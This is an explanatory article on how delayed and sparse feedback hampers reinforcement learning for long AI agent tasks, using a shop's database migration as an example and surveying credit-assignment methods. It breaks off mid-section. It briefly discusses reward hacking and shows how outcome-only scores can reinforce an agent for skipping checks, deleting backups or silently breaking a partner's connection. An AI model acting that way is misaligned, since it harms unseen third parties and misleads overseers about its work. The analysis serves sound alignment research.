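# Feedback delay and unseen consequences when AI agents work on long tasks

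## Why instructions are easier to check, and what long tasks change

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as opening files, running commands and sending messages, and uses the result of each action to choose the next. Most current agents are built on a large language model, and developers train them partly by trial and error. The agent attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and training makes behaviour that led to a good score more likely.

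The method depends on scores that arrive in time and reflect what happened, as they usually do for tasks that take about a minute. An agent that works for hours, weeks or months may take thousands of actions, and some of the results appear long afterwards or are seen only by people whom nobody asks. *Feedback delay* is the time between an action and when a judgement of its results can be used in training.

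Feedback delay matters to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, because a popular alignment strategy relies on good feedback. This strategy trains an agent to follow the instructions of its *principal*, the person or organisation that gives it a task to do on their behalf, and does not try to teach it the principal's deepest values. Instructions seem easier to train for because someone can soon check whether the agent carried them out.

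### Narrow and ambitious goals

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described the two targets in *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, an essay on the website Arbital. An ambitious learner tries to work out a person's preferences over very long-term outcomes well enough to keep pursuing the person's goals if the person died tomorrow. Over months and years, it might adopt subgoals quite unlike the person's own because it judges that they better serve what the person really wants. A narrow learner learns what the person is trying to do now, such as get an appointment on Tuesday, preferably without inconveniencing anyone, or fix a particular bug without creating new problems. It may help correct the person's errors, but only those the person could recognise.

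The ambitious target is hard for reasons that more computing power might not remove. People are unsure how to weigh their own welfare against other people's, and they give inconsistent answers even to simple questions about it. Christiano doubts that "what I want" always refers to a single thing. An ambitious learner would also have to extend these answers to questions nobody has faced, such as which kinds of creature matter morally or what to do with technologies that do not exist yet.

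Christiano calls the narrow approach relatively tractable. He does not make the case in terms of a training signal, but his description implies one. A narrow learner stays with cases its user can judge, and it can keep collecting data and asking questions as circumstances change. The user can therefore give it fairly definite feedback, and in Christiano's examples that feedback is available almost at once. An ambitious learner has no such feedback. Nobody can tell within a week whether an attempt to secure a good future for humanity has succeeded, and two sensible people might still disagree about it a century later.

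Later work on training from human judgement relies heavily on a related assumption. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that, for many tasks, it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the behaviour that leads to it. Someone who could never write a good program may still be able to tell that it works. A bare yes-or-no answer can be as hard to check as to find, they noted, but it is usually easier to check if it comes with an explanation. They defined "easier" as needing less labour, less effort or fewer insights. For long tasks, the definition should also count the time spent waiting for the outcome. A letter from the tax office, for example, takes little skill to interpret but may arrive nine months too late to be of use.

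Christiano saw a different weakness in the narrow approach, which is that a sufficiently clever machine could make much better long-term plans than humans can, and people will eventually want to use them. One reply he suggests is that people may only need help with short-term goals, since with good assistants they can make sophisticated plans themselves. Long tasks raise a more basic problem than whether narrow goals are enough, because they affect whether those goals are still easy to check.

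"Narrow" describes the kind of goal, and the definition doesn't limit how long the work takes. Christiano's two examples are short, but a month-long task can have an equally narrow goal, and the user then has to wait much longer to judge the result. Even the short examples include something that is harder to check than the rest. The user can easily see whether the appointment is on Tuesday, but may never learn whether the agent inconvenienced anyone in arranging it.

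### How a score changes an agent

This kind of training uses reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method. In the standard description, which Leike and colleagues follow, an agent repeatedly takes an action and receives an observation from its environment, such as the contents of a file it has just opened. The agent's *policy* assigns a probability to each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far. An *episode* is one complete attempt at a task during training, from the instruction to the final score. The *reward* is the number that training uses to make the behaviour that earned it more or less likely. In a game, the agent can receive a reward at every step. For office work, the reward often depends only on the finished result, in which case it is called an *outcome reward*.

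Take an agent that sorts a shop's incoming emails into two folders, billing and delivery. Here an episode has a single action. In its simplest form, the update after each episode is

θ_new = θ + α · r · ∇ log π(a | h)

Here θ is the model's adjustable numbers, r is the reward and α is the step size. The policy's probability of taking action a after the history h, which here is just the email, is π(a | h). The gradient, ∇ log π(a | h), is the direction to change θ in to make that action more probable.

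Suppose the policy starts with a 50% chance of picking billing, picks it, and receives a reward of 1 because billing was right. If the policy has one adjustable number for each of the two folders and converts these numbers into probabilities with softmax, a step size of 0.2 raises the probability of billing to about 55%. A reward of 0 would have changed nothing. Trainers commonly subtract the average reward before the update, so that attempts with below-average rewards become less likely.

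The rule contains no term for what the shop wanted, so the shop's wishes can affect the policy only through r. A mistaken r changes the policy as much as a correct one.

With short tasks that is tolerable, because there are so many rewards. If one email takes a minute to sort and score, one copy of the agent collects 1,440 scores a day and 30,240 in three weeks. A hundred copies collect about three million. A checker that errs at random on one email in fifty does little harm, since the other forty-nine outweigh it, but more emails will not help if the checker always makes the same mistake. Developers can also change the policy, see what happens, and change it again many times in a day.

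When an attempt takes three weeks and is scored only at the end, running a hundred copies at once helps by producing a hundred scores, but the first still takes three weeks to arrive. A developer who waits for each batch before adjusting the policy gets about seventeen rounds in a year.

Recent AI progress loosely fits this picture. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, found progress speeding up on three measures, all mainly about programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily verify a correct answer. It cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. On its own, this is weak evidence about feedback, because AI companies had also deliberately targeted those two fields. Delay, like vagueness, makes training harder. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable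 Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is slow to confirm. It gives the example of choosing a new research direction, and reports that models still do worse at work that calls for judgement than at coding.

### Four meanings of "a long task"

Suppose a shop owner tells an agent to move the shop's customer and billing records to a new computer system within three weeks. The goal is narrow in Christiano's sense. The owner can judge whether the move went well without a theory of the good life, and would recognise most failures if shown them.

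The task is also long, but "long" can refer to four different durations, and only some of them delay feedback. The figures below are illustrative.

| Duration | Sorting one email | Moving the shop's records |
|---|---|---|
| Human working time: how long a skilled person would need | One minute | About 120 hours |
| Running time: how long the agent itself works | A few seconds | Perhaps two days, plus waiting for replies |
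| Training episode: from instruction to final score | Under a minute | Running time plus hours or days of checking |
| Time until the consequences are known | Minutes | Minutes for some, months for others, never for a few |

**Human working time** is the duration behind the best-known statistic on long tasks, the *time horizon* published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. To find it, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and usually takes the geometric mean of their successful times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the next step, which is to fit a logistic curve to each agent's results. The curve can be written as

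P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

where t is the human time for a task, b sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and H is the time horizon. When t equals H, the chance of success is one half.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) reported that public models reach up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. METR (2026), in a January note on the measure's limitations, had given the long-run pace as one doubling every six to seven months. If the faster pace held, the horizon would pass the 120 hours of the shop's migration around July 2027.

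That date is uncertain, but the trend is more reliable than any single point on it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) re-analysed earlier METR data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried, while a plausible systematic error in the human timings would shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Equal multiples of human time also don't mean equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for the AI hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. A tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

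Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, pointed to agents that had already written a web browser and a C compiler, jobs that would take a person weeks or months. Both jobs had unusually exact specifications, so the results were probably easy to check.

To be long in this sense, a task must also have parts that depend on one another. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Copying forty thousand customer records one by one is likewise a short task repeated. The migration is long because a decision on the second day about how to number the customers limits what the agent can do with their invoices on the twelfth.

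An agent's **running time** is typically several times shorter than a person's on tasks it completes, partly because it writes code quickly and needs fewer steps. A 27-hour horizon therefore does not mean that an agent works unattended for 27 hours. It might finish in an afternoon, or take longer than a person if it has to wait for somebody at the shop to answer a question.

**The training episode** includes the checking, because it ends only when the score is in. Developers can train the agent on a copy of the records or an invented shop instead of the live one, and run hundreds of attempts in parallel. The attempts themselves can take much less time than the whole process, as in METR's evaluations, which are tests and not training. METR makes six runs on each task, about a thousand in all. In theory the runs need only around a day, but the whole process typically takes at least one to two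 weeks. Some of that time goes to preparation and to restarts after something breaks. Although the tasks are scored automatically, people also have to read suspicious runs for signs of *reward hacking*, which means raising the score by means that do not serve what the principal wanted.

Developers can shorten episodes by cutting a project into pieces, which Cotra observes is easier for long projects than for short ones. Several people cannot usefully share the debugging of one failing test, because each step depends on the exact state the last one left. But a team can divide a month of software work into parts, coordinate them with a design document, and work on them in parallel, often finishing sooner than one person would. One of Cotra's colleagues therefore proposed measuring a task's difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. Cotra doubts that the division is ever perfectly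 clean, since dividing a six-month project well enough might itself take two months.

**The time until the consequences are known** determines feedback delay, and none of these savings shortens it. Neither a faster model nor a bigger team brings the end of the tax year forward. METR's figures don't measure this time either. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, with success criteria that a program can apply as soon as the agent stops. This is a sensible way to measure capability, but it makes the wait for consequences close to zero. The 27 hours and the 3.6 months measure only human working time. They show that agents are becoming able to take on jobs like the shop's, but not how to train an agent to do such jobs well when part of the result isn't known until December.

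### Four kinds of consequence

Suppose the agent finishes the migration on time, in April, and the records load. A short program can count the customers in both systems, compare the unpaid balances and confirm within minutes that they match. Anyone can see this result at the end of the task, and it can be used to calculate a reward in every practice run.

The agent also wrote several thousand lines of code to convert the old records, and the shop will need that code again when it adds a second branch. The code works, but it is tangled, with the same rule repeated in five places and no explanation of why. The owner cannot see this, but an experienced engineer could by reading the code for a few hours on the last day. The information is therefore available when the episode ends, but getting it takes an expert's time. In practice, METR found that agents' results drop substantially when their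 work is scored as a whole rather than by an algorithm.

A third consequence is visible only later. Some of the shop's customers are charities that pay a reduced rate of tax, and the agent put their status in a field that the new system ignores. Balances carried over from the old system are correct, so the comparison in April finds nothing wrong. New invoices charge the charities too much, but by amounts so small that nobody complains. The accountant finds the mistake at year-end while preparing the tax return. Nobody then disputes that it is a mistake, and in that respect the narrow goal keeps its advantage over the ambitious one. But the judgement comes eight months after the action, and by then the developer may have finished training that model and replaced it.

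The last consequence never reaches the owner. A delivery firm used to collect new addresses from the old system every night, through a connection that no one at the shop remembered. The agent cut that connection when it switched the old system off. Staff at the delivery firm assumed the fault was theirs and began typing in the addresses by hand from the order slips. Parcels still arrive, but the extra work falls on people who have no part in scoring the agent. Waiting longer to score it does not help, because there is no point at which the owner would find out.

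The boundaries between these cases depend on who looks and when. If an accountant had issued one trial invoice to a charity in April, they would have found the tax error that afternoon. If the delivery firm had called to complain, the owner would have learned of the broken connection within a day. But each of those checks takes effort, and someone has to think of it beforehand.

If the reward depends only on whether the records load, a careful migration and one with all three hidden faults receive the same reward, and training reinforces both on the same basis. It may even favour the faulty one, because tracing forgotten connections takes time and an agent that skips the work is more likely to meet the deadline. The owner would object to the tangled code, the wrong tax field and the broken connection if they came up. Which of these faults can training learn from?

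## Sharing one final score among thousands of actions

Suppose the final check does catch a fault. The agent moves the shop's records, the unpaid balances in the two systems don't match, and the attempt scores 0. The score is correct and arrives on time, but it doesn't show which action caused the fault. The agent took perhaps three thousand actions, nearly all sound, and the fault came from one on the fourth day, when it rounded some currency conversions. *Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which actions in an episode caused the result, so that training can strengthen or weaken them.

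### The same number for every action

The update rule for sorting emails had only one action to adjust. For longer episodes, the standard formula adds up one term per action. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, write it in essentially this form:

∇J(θ) = E[ Σ_t A_t · ∇ log π(a_t | h_t) ]

J(θ) is the policy's average reward, and ∇J(θ) is the direction to change the model's numbers θ to raise that reward. E means an average over attempts, a_t is the action at step t, and h_t is everything that happened before it. A_t is the action's *advantage*, or how much better the expected result is after this action than it usually is from the same point. Training makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

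Ideally, the rounding would get a large negative advantage and the other 2,999 actions would get advantages near zero. The formula doesn't supply these values. One way to estimate them is to train a second model, a *critic*, to predict the final score from each point in the episode. A sudden drop in the prediction then marks a bad action. When the agent is a language model, the critic is often about as large as the agent, and Tan and colleagues note that its estimates are poor when a long episode has a single reward at the end.

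Many developers therefore use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has no critic. It runs a group of attempts at the same task and compares their rewards:

A_i = (R_i − μ) / σ

R_i is the reward of attempt i, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The formula has no t, so every action in an attempt gets the same advantage.

Say eight copies of the agent attempt the migration, and two pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Every action in the two successes gets +1.73, and every action in the six failures gets −0.58. If one attempt failed only because of the rounding, training also discourages its 2,999 sound actions. If the agent carelessly deleted a backup in one of the successes, training encourages the deletion as strongly as the careful checks around it.

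GRPO works because much of this cancels out over many attempts. Suppose both successful attempts and three of the six failed ones try the import on a small sample first. The advantages for this trial import add up to 2 × 1.73 − 3 × 0.58, or about +1.73, so training strengthens it. If all eight attempts include it, the sum is zero. Training strengthens or weakens an action only to the extent that its presence correlates with the final score, so a habit that all the attempts share gets no net push, however good or bad it is.

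When an action has a small effect, it takes a great many attempts for the effects of other actions to cancel out. If a careless step lowers the chance of success from 25% to 24%, an ordinary statistical test (with 80% power at the 5% level) would need about 29,000 attempts with the step and 29,000 without it to detect the difference. A hundred agents that each sort one email a minute could make those 58,000 attempts in under ten hours, but a hundred agents on three-week migrations would take 33 years. Training can work with much less certainty about any single step, and a developer can run more than a hundred copies. Still, as more actions contribute to a result, the effect of a typical action gets smaller and harder to detect.

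The problem is worse when the agent rarely succeeds. If it completes the migration 1% of the time, a group of eight attempts has a 1 − 0.99⁸, or 7.7%, chance of including at least one success. In the other groups, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy doesn't change. The developer has to run about thirteen groups, or 104 attempts, for each group that changes the policy.

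### At most one bit per attempt

Information theory sets a limit on any method that learns from the score alone. How much information a pass or fail carries depends on how uncertain it was beforehand. If the chance of success is p, the average information in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit when p is 50%, 0.81 bits at 25%, and 0.08 bits at 1%. It is also 0.08 bits at 99%, so a developer trying to improve an agent that is already fairly reliable gets little information from each score. The formula does not include the length of the attempt, so sorting an email and completing a three-week migration have the same ceiling for the same p.

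The philosopher Toby Ord compared reinforcement learning with pretraining, the earlier stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in existing text, in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. By his estimate, the model can learn up to 16 bits of information from each token early in pretraining and about 3 bits for most of it. In reinforcement learning, the model may write a million tokens before it receives one pass or fail, which is at most one bit. Ord based the million-token figure on METR's tests of OpenAI's o3, which could then complete tasks of about an hour and a half with 50% success. METR let o3 use about 16 million tokens per task, including those it read, and Ord guessed that about a million were output. On that basis, reinforcement learning on long tasks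 provides roughly a millionth as much information as pretraining for the same amount of computing. Ord cites the writer Steve Newman, who pointed out that an agent trained to run a project for a month would get a single bit to learn from in that month.

If exactly one of a thousand actions causes the failures, and each is equally likely to be the cause, identifying it takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits of information. Even with perfectly designed experiments, a developer who had only the scores would need at least ten attempts if each attempt had an even chance of passing, and at least 123 if each had a 1% chance.

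Ord presents these figures as upper limits and gives reasons to put less weight on them. A score can have more than two values. If the shop's checker marks customers, balances, invoices and addresses separately, the result can carry up to four bits. A score given as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, though Ord doubts that a model would get more than a few useful bits from it. Some bits are also more useful than others. It is nearly always worth knowing whether the task succeeded, but rarely worth knowing the exact wording of a hasty forum comment.

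The example of the thousand suspects leaves out prior knowledge. For a model trained on a great deal of text about moving databases, the thousand actions aren't equally likely suspects. If it can narrow them down to four, two bits are enough to identify the right one. This may be part of why METR's time horizons have kept growing so quickly. Ord's explanation is that reinforcement learning deepens narrow skills on top of the breadth that pretraining provides. He expected reinforcement learning to produce fewer abilities in areas nobody trained for.

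### When a total is enough

An alternative to one final score is *process supervision*, which rewards individual steps on their own merits rather than by the final result. It takes a lot of human labour, and developers have paid for it partly because they assumed that learning from a final score is fundamentally harder than learning from step-by-step rewards. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that under certain conditions it is not much harder.

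Restaurant bills illustrate the basic idea. Soup and fish cost £20, soup and pasta cost £16, and salad and fish cost £18. Replacing fish with pasta lowers the bill by £4, so someone who has never seen the menu can work out that salad and pasta cost £14. The soup could cost £6 or £8, but they don't need to know which to predict the next bill. When diners order dishes in different combinations, their bills provide enough information to work out the price of new combinations.

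Jia and colleagues do the same with episodes. They take a fixed set of past episodes, each with only a total reward, and find the step rewards whose sums best fit the totals. They then fill in these estimated step rewards in a second set of episodes and hand it to an ordinary algorithm that expects a reward at every step. Their theorem bounds the error in the predicted total for any policy π. With probability at least 1 − δ,

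|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ c · H^(3/2) · √( C · ln(|𝓡|/δ) / n )

J(π) is the policy's true average total and Ĵ(π) is the total that the estimated step rewards predict. H is the number of steps in an episode, n is the number of episodes in the data, |𝓡| is the number of reward functions under consideration, and c is a constant. C measures how well the old data cover what the new policy does.

The error grows as a power of H, not exponentially, but the power is large. Keeping the bound fixed as H rises from 10 to 1,000 takes a million times as many episodes. That is an upper limit on the number needed, and Jia and colleagues leave open whether it can be lowered.

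The proof has to deal with errors that cancel. An estimate could be far too high for the first half of an episode and far too low for the second, and still fit the total. But if many episodes pass through the same situation in the middle, different beginnings are combined with different endings, and the errors stop cancelling.

The conditions cause problems for long agent tasks. The total must be a sum of step rewards that each depend only on the current state and action, and the true reward function must be among those considered. A pass or fail at the end of the migration meets the first condition trivially, with a reward of zero for every step except the last. The estimated rewards then give no information about the rounding on day four, and the ordinary algorithm still has to trace the failure back to it.

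Coverage is the bigger obstacle. C is the largest ratio, across all states and actions, of how often the new policy takes an action in a state to how often the old data contain that action in that state. Suppose an episode consists of 20 choices between two options, the old data chose at random, and the situation at each step doesn't depend on earlier choices. Each option at a given step appears in about half the episodes, so C is at most 2, but any particular sequence of 20 choices appears in only about one in a million episodes. A guarantee that depended on covering whole sequences would therefore be useless, and the theorem's guarantee depends on C instead.

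For a language model, however, the state is usually the whole text so far, which by the last step contains the entire sequence. Jia and colleagues, analysing a related training method, point out that coverage of states then becomes coverage of whole episodes. In the example, this raises C from 2 to about a million. Two migrations might reach an identical database on the fifth day even though their transcripts will never be identical, so the stronger guarantee would apply if the reward depended only on the database.

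The theorem also assumes that the data already exist, but an agent in training collects its own by trying things. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) extended the analysis to that case in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*. With good coverage and suitable function classes, their algorithm needs at most about H times as many episodes as a standard method that sees a reward at every step. But they also constructed two-step problems in which any algorithm that sees only the total reward needs a number of episodes that grows exponentially in d, the number of features that the reward depends on. With a reward for each step, about d²/ε² episodes are enough to come within ε of the best policy in these problems. They also showed that the natural way to adapt the recipe for existing data, which is to fit step rewards first and explore afterwards, can fail however many episodes the agent runs,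 because a wrong estimate may keep the agent away from the places where it would discover the mistake.

So whether an agent can learn from total scores depends on whether its attempts pass through common situations and whether the reward has a simple structure, not on the length of the episode alone. Learning from totals may well work for a thousand small imports into the same database, but it probably won't for a three-week project in which each decision changes what comes next.

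### Dividing the score after the attempt

The idea of turning a final score into step rewards is older than language-model agents. In *RUDDER* (2018), Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues studied how learning slows with delay, measured as the number of steps between an action and its reward. Temporal-difference learning, one classic family of methods, corrects the estimate for each step using the estimate for the next, so the effect of a final reward moves back one step at a time and shrinks as it does. If all estimates start at zero and each correction covers a tenth of the gap, the first change to reach an action ten steps from the end is a ten-billionth of the reward. Arjona-Medina and colleagues proved that the number of updates these methods need can grow exponentially with the delay. Monte Carlo methods, the other family, score each action by the complete result, as GRPO does. This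 avoids passing the reward back step by step but mixes in the effects of everything else that happened.

RUDDER trains a network to predict the final score at every point in a finished episode, then rewards each action by how much it changes the prediction. A trial import that raises the predicted chance of success from 0.3 to 0.5 gets +0.2, and the rounding gets −0.5 if it lowers that chance from 0.6 to 0.1. A correction at the end makes these rewards add up to the original score, so the best policy stays the same.

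In one test, an agent on a grid had to walk to a time bomb and defuse it, but each move towards the bomb brought a small penalty and each move away brought a small reward. The large reward came only at the end, and only half the time. RUDDER learned the task in fewer episodes than every other method tested, at every delay, and its lead over a temporal-difference method grew exponentially with the delay. Its advantage was smaller on 52 Atari games, where it finished with the higher average score in 29 and the method it built on did so in 23. The RUDDER paper warns that the predicting network has trouble with very long sequences and can introduce false rewards.

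Methods for language-model agents now use the model itself in place of a separate predictor. Tan and colleagues call theirs HCAPO. After an attempt, they show the model how it ended and compute how probable the model would now find each action it took. For an action made up of |a| tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the score is

s_t = exp( (1/|a|) · Σ_j log π(y_j | earlier tokens, h_t, the ending) )

which is the geometric mean of the tokens' probabilities. (The full formula also has a setting that sharpens the differences.) They divide each score by the average for the attempt to get a ratio ρ_t. If three actions score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the ratios are 1.5, 1 and 0.5, before a cap on extreme values. Multiplying the ratio by the final reward, slightly discounted for the steps still to come, gives the action's hindsight value Q_t. The advantage is then

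A_t = (R − μ)/σ + ω · (Q_t − μ_Q)/σ_Q

The first part is the GRPO advantage, μ_Q and σ_Q are the mean and standard deviation of the hindsight values, and ω sets how much those values count.

HCAPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household chores in text form, from 77.6% under GRPO to 91.4%. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the rate rose from 66.1% to 73.8%. The extra scoring took about 8% of the training time. GiGPO, an earlier method that doesn't use hindsight, achieved most of the same gain, reaching 90.8% on ALFWorld and 72.8% on WebShop. It finds moments in different attempts when the agent saw the same thing, and compares how well each attempt went from there.

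HCAPO also treats successes and failures differently. Tan and colleagues set any negative hindsight correction in a successful attempt to zero, so deleting the backup would still get the full +1.73, although more relevant steps could now get more. In a failed attempt, the reward and every hindsight value are zero, so the ratios have no effect and cannot single out the rounding.

In *RELACE*, Chakrabarti and Indurthi (2026) identified a weakness in the ratio. An action may look probable in hindsight only because it was probable all along, as opening the customer table would be in any migration. They therefore score each action with and without the ending and use the difference. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, they reached 96.35% on ALFWorld and 79.43% on WebShop, about 9 and 11 points above Tan and colleagues' published figures for a model of the same size. These gains can't be attributed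 to the ratio alone, because the method also compares matching situations, as GiGPO does.

Those comparisons raise a question of their own, which is how far to trust them. A comparison of whole attempts treats every action alike. A comparison from a matching moment is more specific, but it often rests on a handful of cases. GiGPO adds the two in fixed proportion. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduced GACA, which varies the proportion according to how surprising the agent's response was. It takes the average negative log-probability of the response's tokens and divides it by the average for the attempt to get a surprise score c_t. Then

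λ_t = min(0.5 + 0.25 · c_t, 1)

A_t = (1 − λ_t) · A_episode + λ_t · A_step

A response of average surprise gets a λ of 0.75, and for one at least twice as surprising, only the step comparison counts. Suppose an action in a successful attempt has an episode advantage of +1.73 but a step advantage of −1, because other attempts finished sooner from the same point. At average surprise, its combined advantage is 0.25 × 1.73 − 0.75, or −0.32. Training then discourages the action even though the attempt succeeded, which GRPO alone would not do.

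On ALFWorld with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GACA reached 96.88%, compared with 85.94% using only whole attempts, 84.60% using only step comparisons, and 93.05% for the best fixed mixture. Shuffling the surprise scores within each attempt lowered the result to 88.54%, which is good evidence that it matters which actions get which weight. The size of the advantage is less certain, because the developers trained one model of each size and reported the best checkpoint they evaluated. The stated margins of error therefore don't include variation between training runs.

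The matching that GACA takes from GiGPO is also less reliable on long projects. Two migrations may number the customers differently on the second day but show the agent the same screen on the twelfth. The same action can then be right in one migration and wrong in the other, but a comparison based on the screen would treat the two situations as alike.

Self-Credit, from researchers at Meta and two universities, deals with attempts too long to fit in the model's working context. When the context fills up, the agent writes a summary, continues from that, and cites the earlier turns that gave it important evidence. (A turn is one action and the response to it.) Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Credit*, then check these citations against other attempts at the same question. They count two searches as the same if they bring up largely the same documents, and multiply the GRPO advantage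 of each cited turn by a weight:

- In a successful attempt, a cited turn normally gets a moderate boost. The boost is larger if at least two successes and no failures cite a matching turn, and there is none if a failure cites one too.
- In a failed attempt, a cited turn gets a larger penalty if at least two failures and no successes cite a matching turn. Otherwise its advantage stays as it was.

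They tested the method on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of questions that take many searches to answer. A 32-billion-parameter model answered 47.0% correctly, against 41.4% for the best rival method and 33.3% for GRPO. An 8-billion-parameter model got 40.6%, against 32.1% and 27.7%. The test set has only 83 questions, so the lead over the best rival is about five questions for the larger model and seven for the smaller, averaged over three runs. Without the extra penalties for failure, the smaller model scored 26.5%, below plain GRPO, because it learned to keep searching and never commit to an answer.

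### From forty turns to three weeks

| Method | What decides an action's share | Test and model size | Success rate | Length of an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAPO | How well the action fits the known ending | ALFWorld, 7B | 91.4% (GRPO: 77.6%) | At most 50 steps |
| HCAPO | The same | WebShop, 7B | 73.8% (GRPO: 66.1%) | About 6 steps after training |
| GACA | How surprising the response was | ALFWorld, 1.5B | 96.88% (best fixed mixture: 93.05%) | At most 50 steps |
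| Self-Credit | Citations, compared across attempts | BrowseComp-Plus, 32B | 47.0% (best rival: 41.4%) | About 39 turns |
| Self-Credit | The same | BrowseComp-Plus, 8B | 40.6% (best rival: 32.1%) | About 38 turns |

The titles of these papers call such tasks long-horizon, and they are long compared with answering a single question. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, gives a typical range of 10 to more than 100 turns for agents. In one set-up for repairing real software, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. A migration of three thousand actions has more than seventy times as many actions as a Self-Credit attempt.

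The difference in waiting time is larger still. In all these tests, a program or another model can score the attempt as soon as it ends. The experiments therefore show how well a method divides a score, but they don't test what happens when the score takes weeks to arrive. If a method needs half as many attempts as GRPO, that is a real saving on a three-week task, but each attempt still takes three weeks.

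With the same model and the same final scores, changing only how the scores are divided among actions can raise success by ten points or more. The methods do this by guessing which actions were important, based on the model's view of the ending, its surprise, or its citations. These guesses help when the transcript contains the cause. An error message on the fourth day may help the model identify the rounding as the cause.

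Zhang proved that when the transcript leaves out something that affected the result, the history, the action and the outcome together may not show whether the action helped or hurt. Suppose an agent sends records in parts whenever the server is busy and in one batch whenever it is quiet, the log doesn't record how busy the server is, and every transfer succeeds. Sending in parts might always work, while a single batch would have failed on the busy server. Or a single batch might always work, while sending in parts would have failed on the quiet server because the connection times out. The log is the same in both cases, so more logs like it would not help. Of the 42 methods that Zhang's survey examined in full, only 10 explicitly address the possibility that the history omits something the outcome depended on.

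One reliable solution is for the developer to restore the exact situation before an action, then run on from there both with the action and with an alternative. The average difference in final scores measures what the action contributed. Jia and colleagues proved that advantages estimated from such reruns can serve as step rewards without changing which policy is best. But the developer has to wait for each rerun to finish before scoring it. A migration restored to its second day still takes nineteen more days. The developer also has to restore everything that affects the result, which is possible with a copy of a database but much harder once customers have received their invoices.

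Without new attempts, the final scores limit what any of these methods can do. Chakrabarti and Indurthi note that in their formula, a final reward of zero makes every reweighted return zero, whatever the hindsight scores. When all eight attempts fail, as they usually do at a 1% success rate, HCAPO and Self-Credit have no credit to divide, and GACA has only its small penalties for invalid commands. Self-Credit's weights are never negative, so the final score alone determines whether a cited turn gains or loses credit. If the step that switched off the old system is cited in two successful migrations and in no failed ones, Self-Credit reinforces it more strongly than GRPO would, even though switching off that system broke the connection to the delivery firm.

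In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on long agent tasks. They found that researchers in both training and evaluation create more detailed signals for individual steps because a single final result becomes less informative as tasks get longer. They warned that if the training and testing signals rest on the same assumptions about what counts as progress, both may be wrong together.

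Suppose all eight migrations put the charities' tax status in the field that the new system ignores, and two pass the check in April. Both the passing and the failing attempts contain the mistake, so under GRPO its advantages add up to zero. Hindsight doesn't help, because the ending that the model sees is a set of matching balances. Comparing attempts doesn't help either, because every attempt made the same mistake. Training can correct it only with information from outside the April score, such as a person's or another model's judgement of that step, or the accountant's discovery in December.

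## Outcomes that arrive after training has ended

If METR's recent pace held, public models would complete tasks nearly five times as long by the time the accountant found the tax error in December. Training can go ahead without that late result because the score simply leaves it out. Suppose the full value of a migration is

R = R_April + R_December

and the developer knows only the first term when training ends. An agent that skips the trial invoice finishes a little sooner, which adds 0.02 to its April score. The tax error it misses would take off 0.5 in December. Training strengthens the habit of skipping, since the only number available went up.

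### A hundred updates in eight years

Even a one-month delay is hard to work with. If every update must wait 30 days for the results of the current model's attempts, 100 successive updates take 3,000 days, or about eight years. As with the three-week attempts, running more agents in parallel makes each update more reliable but doesn't shorten the wait.

The developer could overlap the waits by starting a new batch of attempts every day. From day 30, results would arrive daily, and the hundredth update would happen on day 129. But each batch would come from a version of the model that was a month old and up to 30 updates behind.

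Some training waits for real events. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to forecast the news. At 20:00 each day, the system gives the agent a batch of questions, such as whether the day's highest temperature in Dallas will be 84–85°F. The agent searches the web and gives a probability. At 20:30 the next day, the system looks up what happened, calculates the reward and updates the model. Three open models became more accurate and better calibrated over successive rounds, so a delay doesn't in itself prevent reinforcement learning.

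FutureWorld keeps the delay to a day by using only questions that should have an answer by the next evening, which would exclude a question about the shop's tax return. If the source hasn't published an answer by then, the system marks the question as unresolved and leaves it out of the scoring. Forecasting is also an unusually easy case because a forecast doesn't change the weather, so the developer can compare the forecast with the outcome without working out how the agent's actions affected that outcome.

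### Learning from an older model's attempts

The formula for improving a policy averages over what that policy does, so attempts by an older model need a correction. For a single action, it is the ratio

ρ = π_new(a | h) / π_old(a | h)

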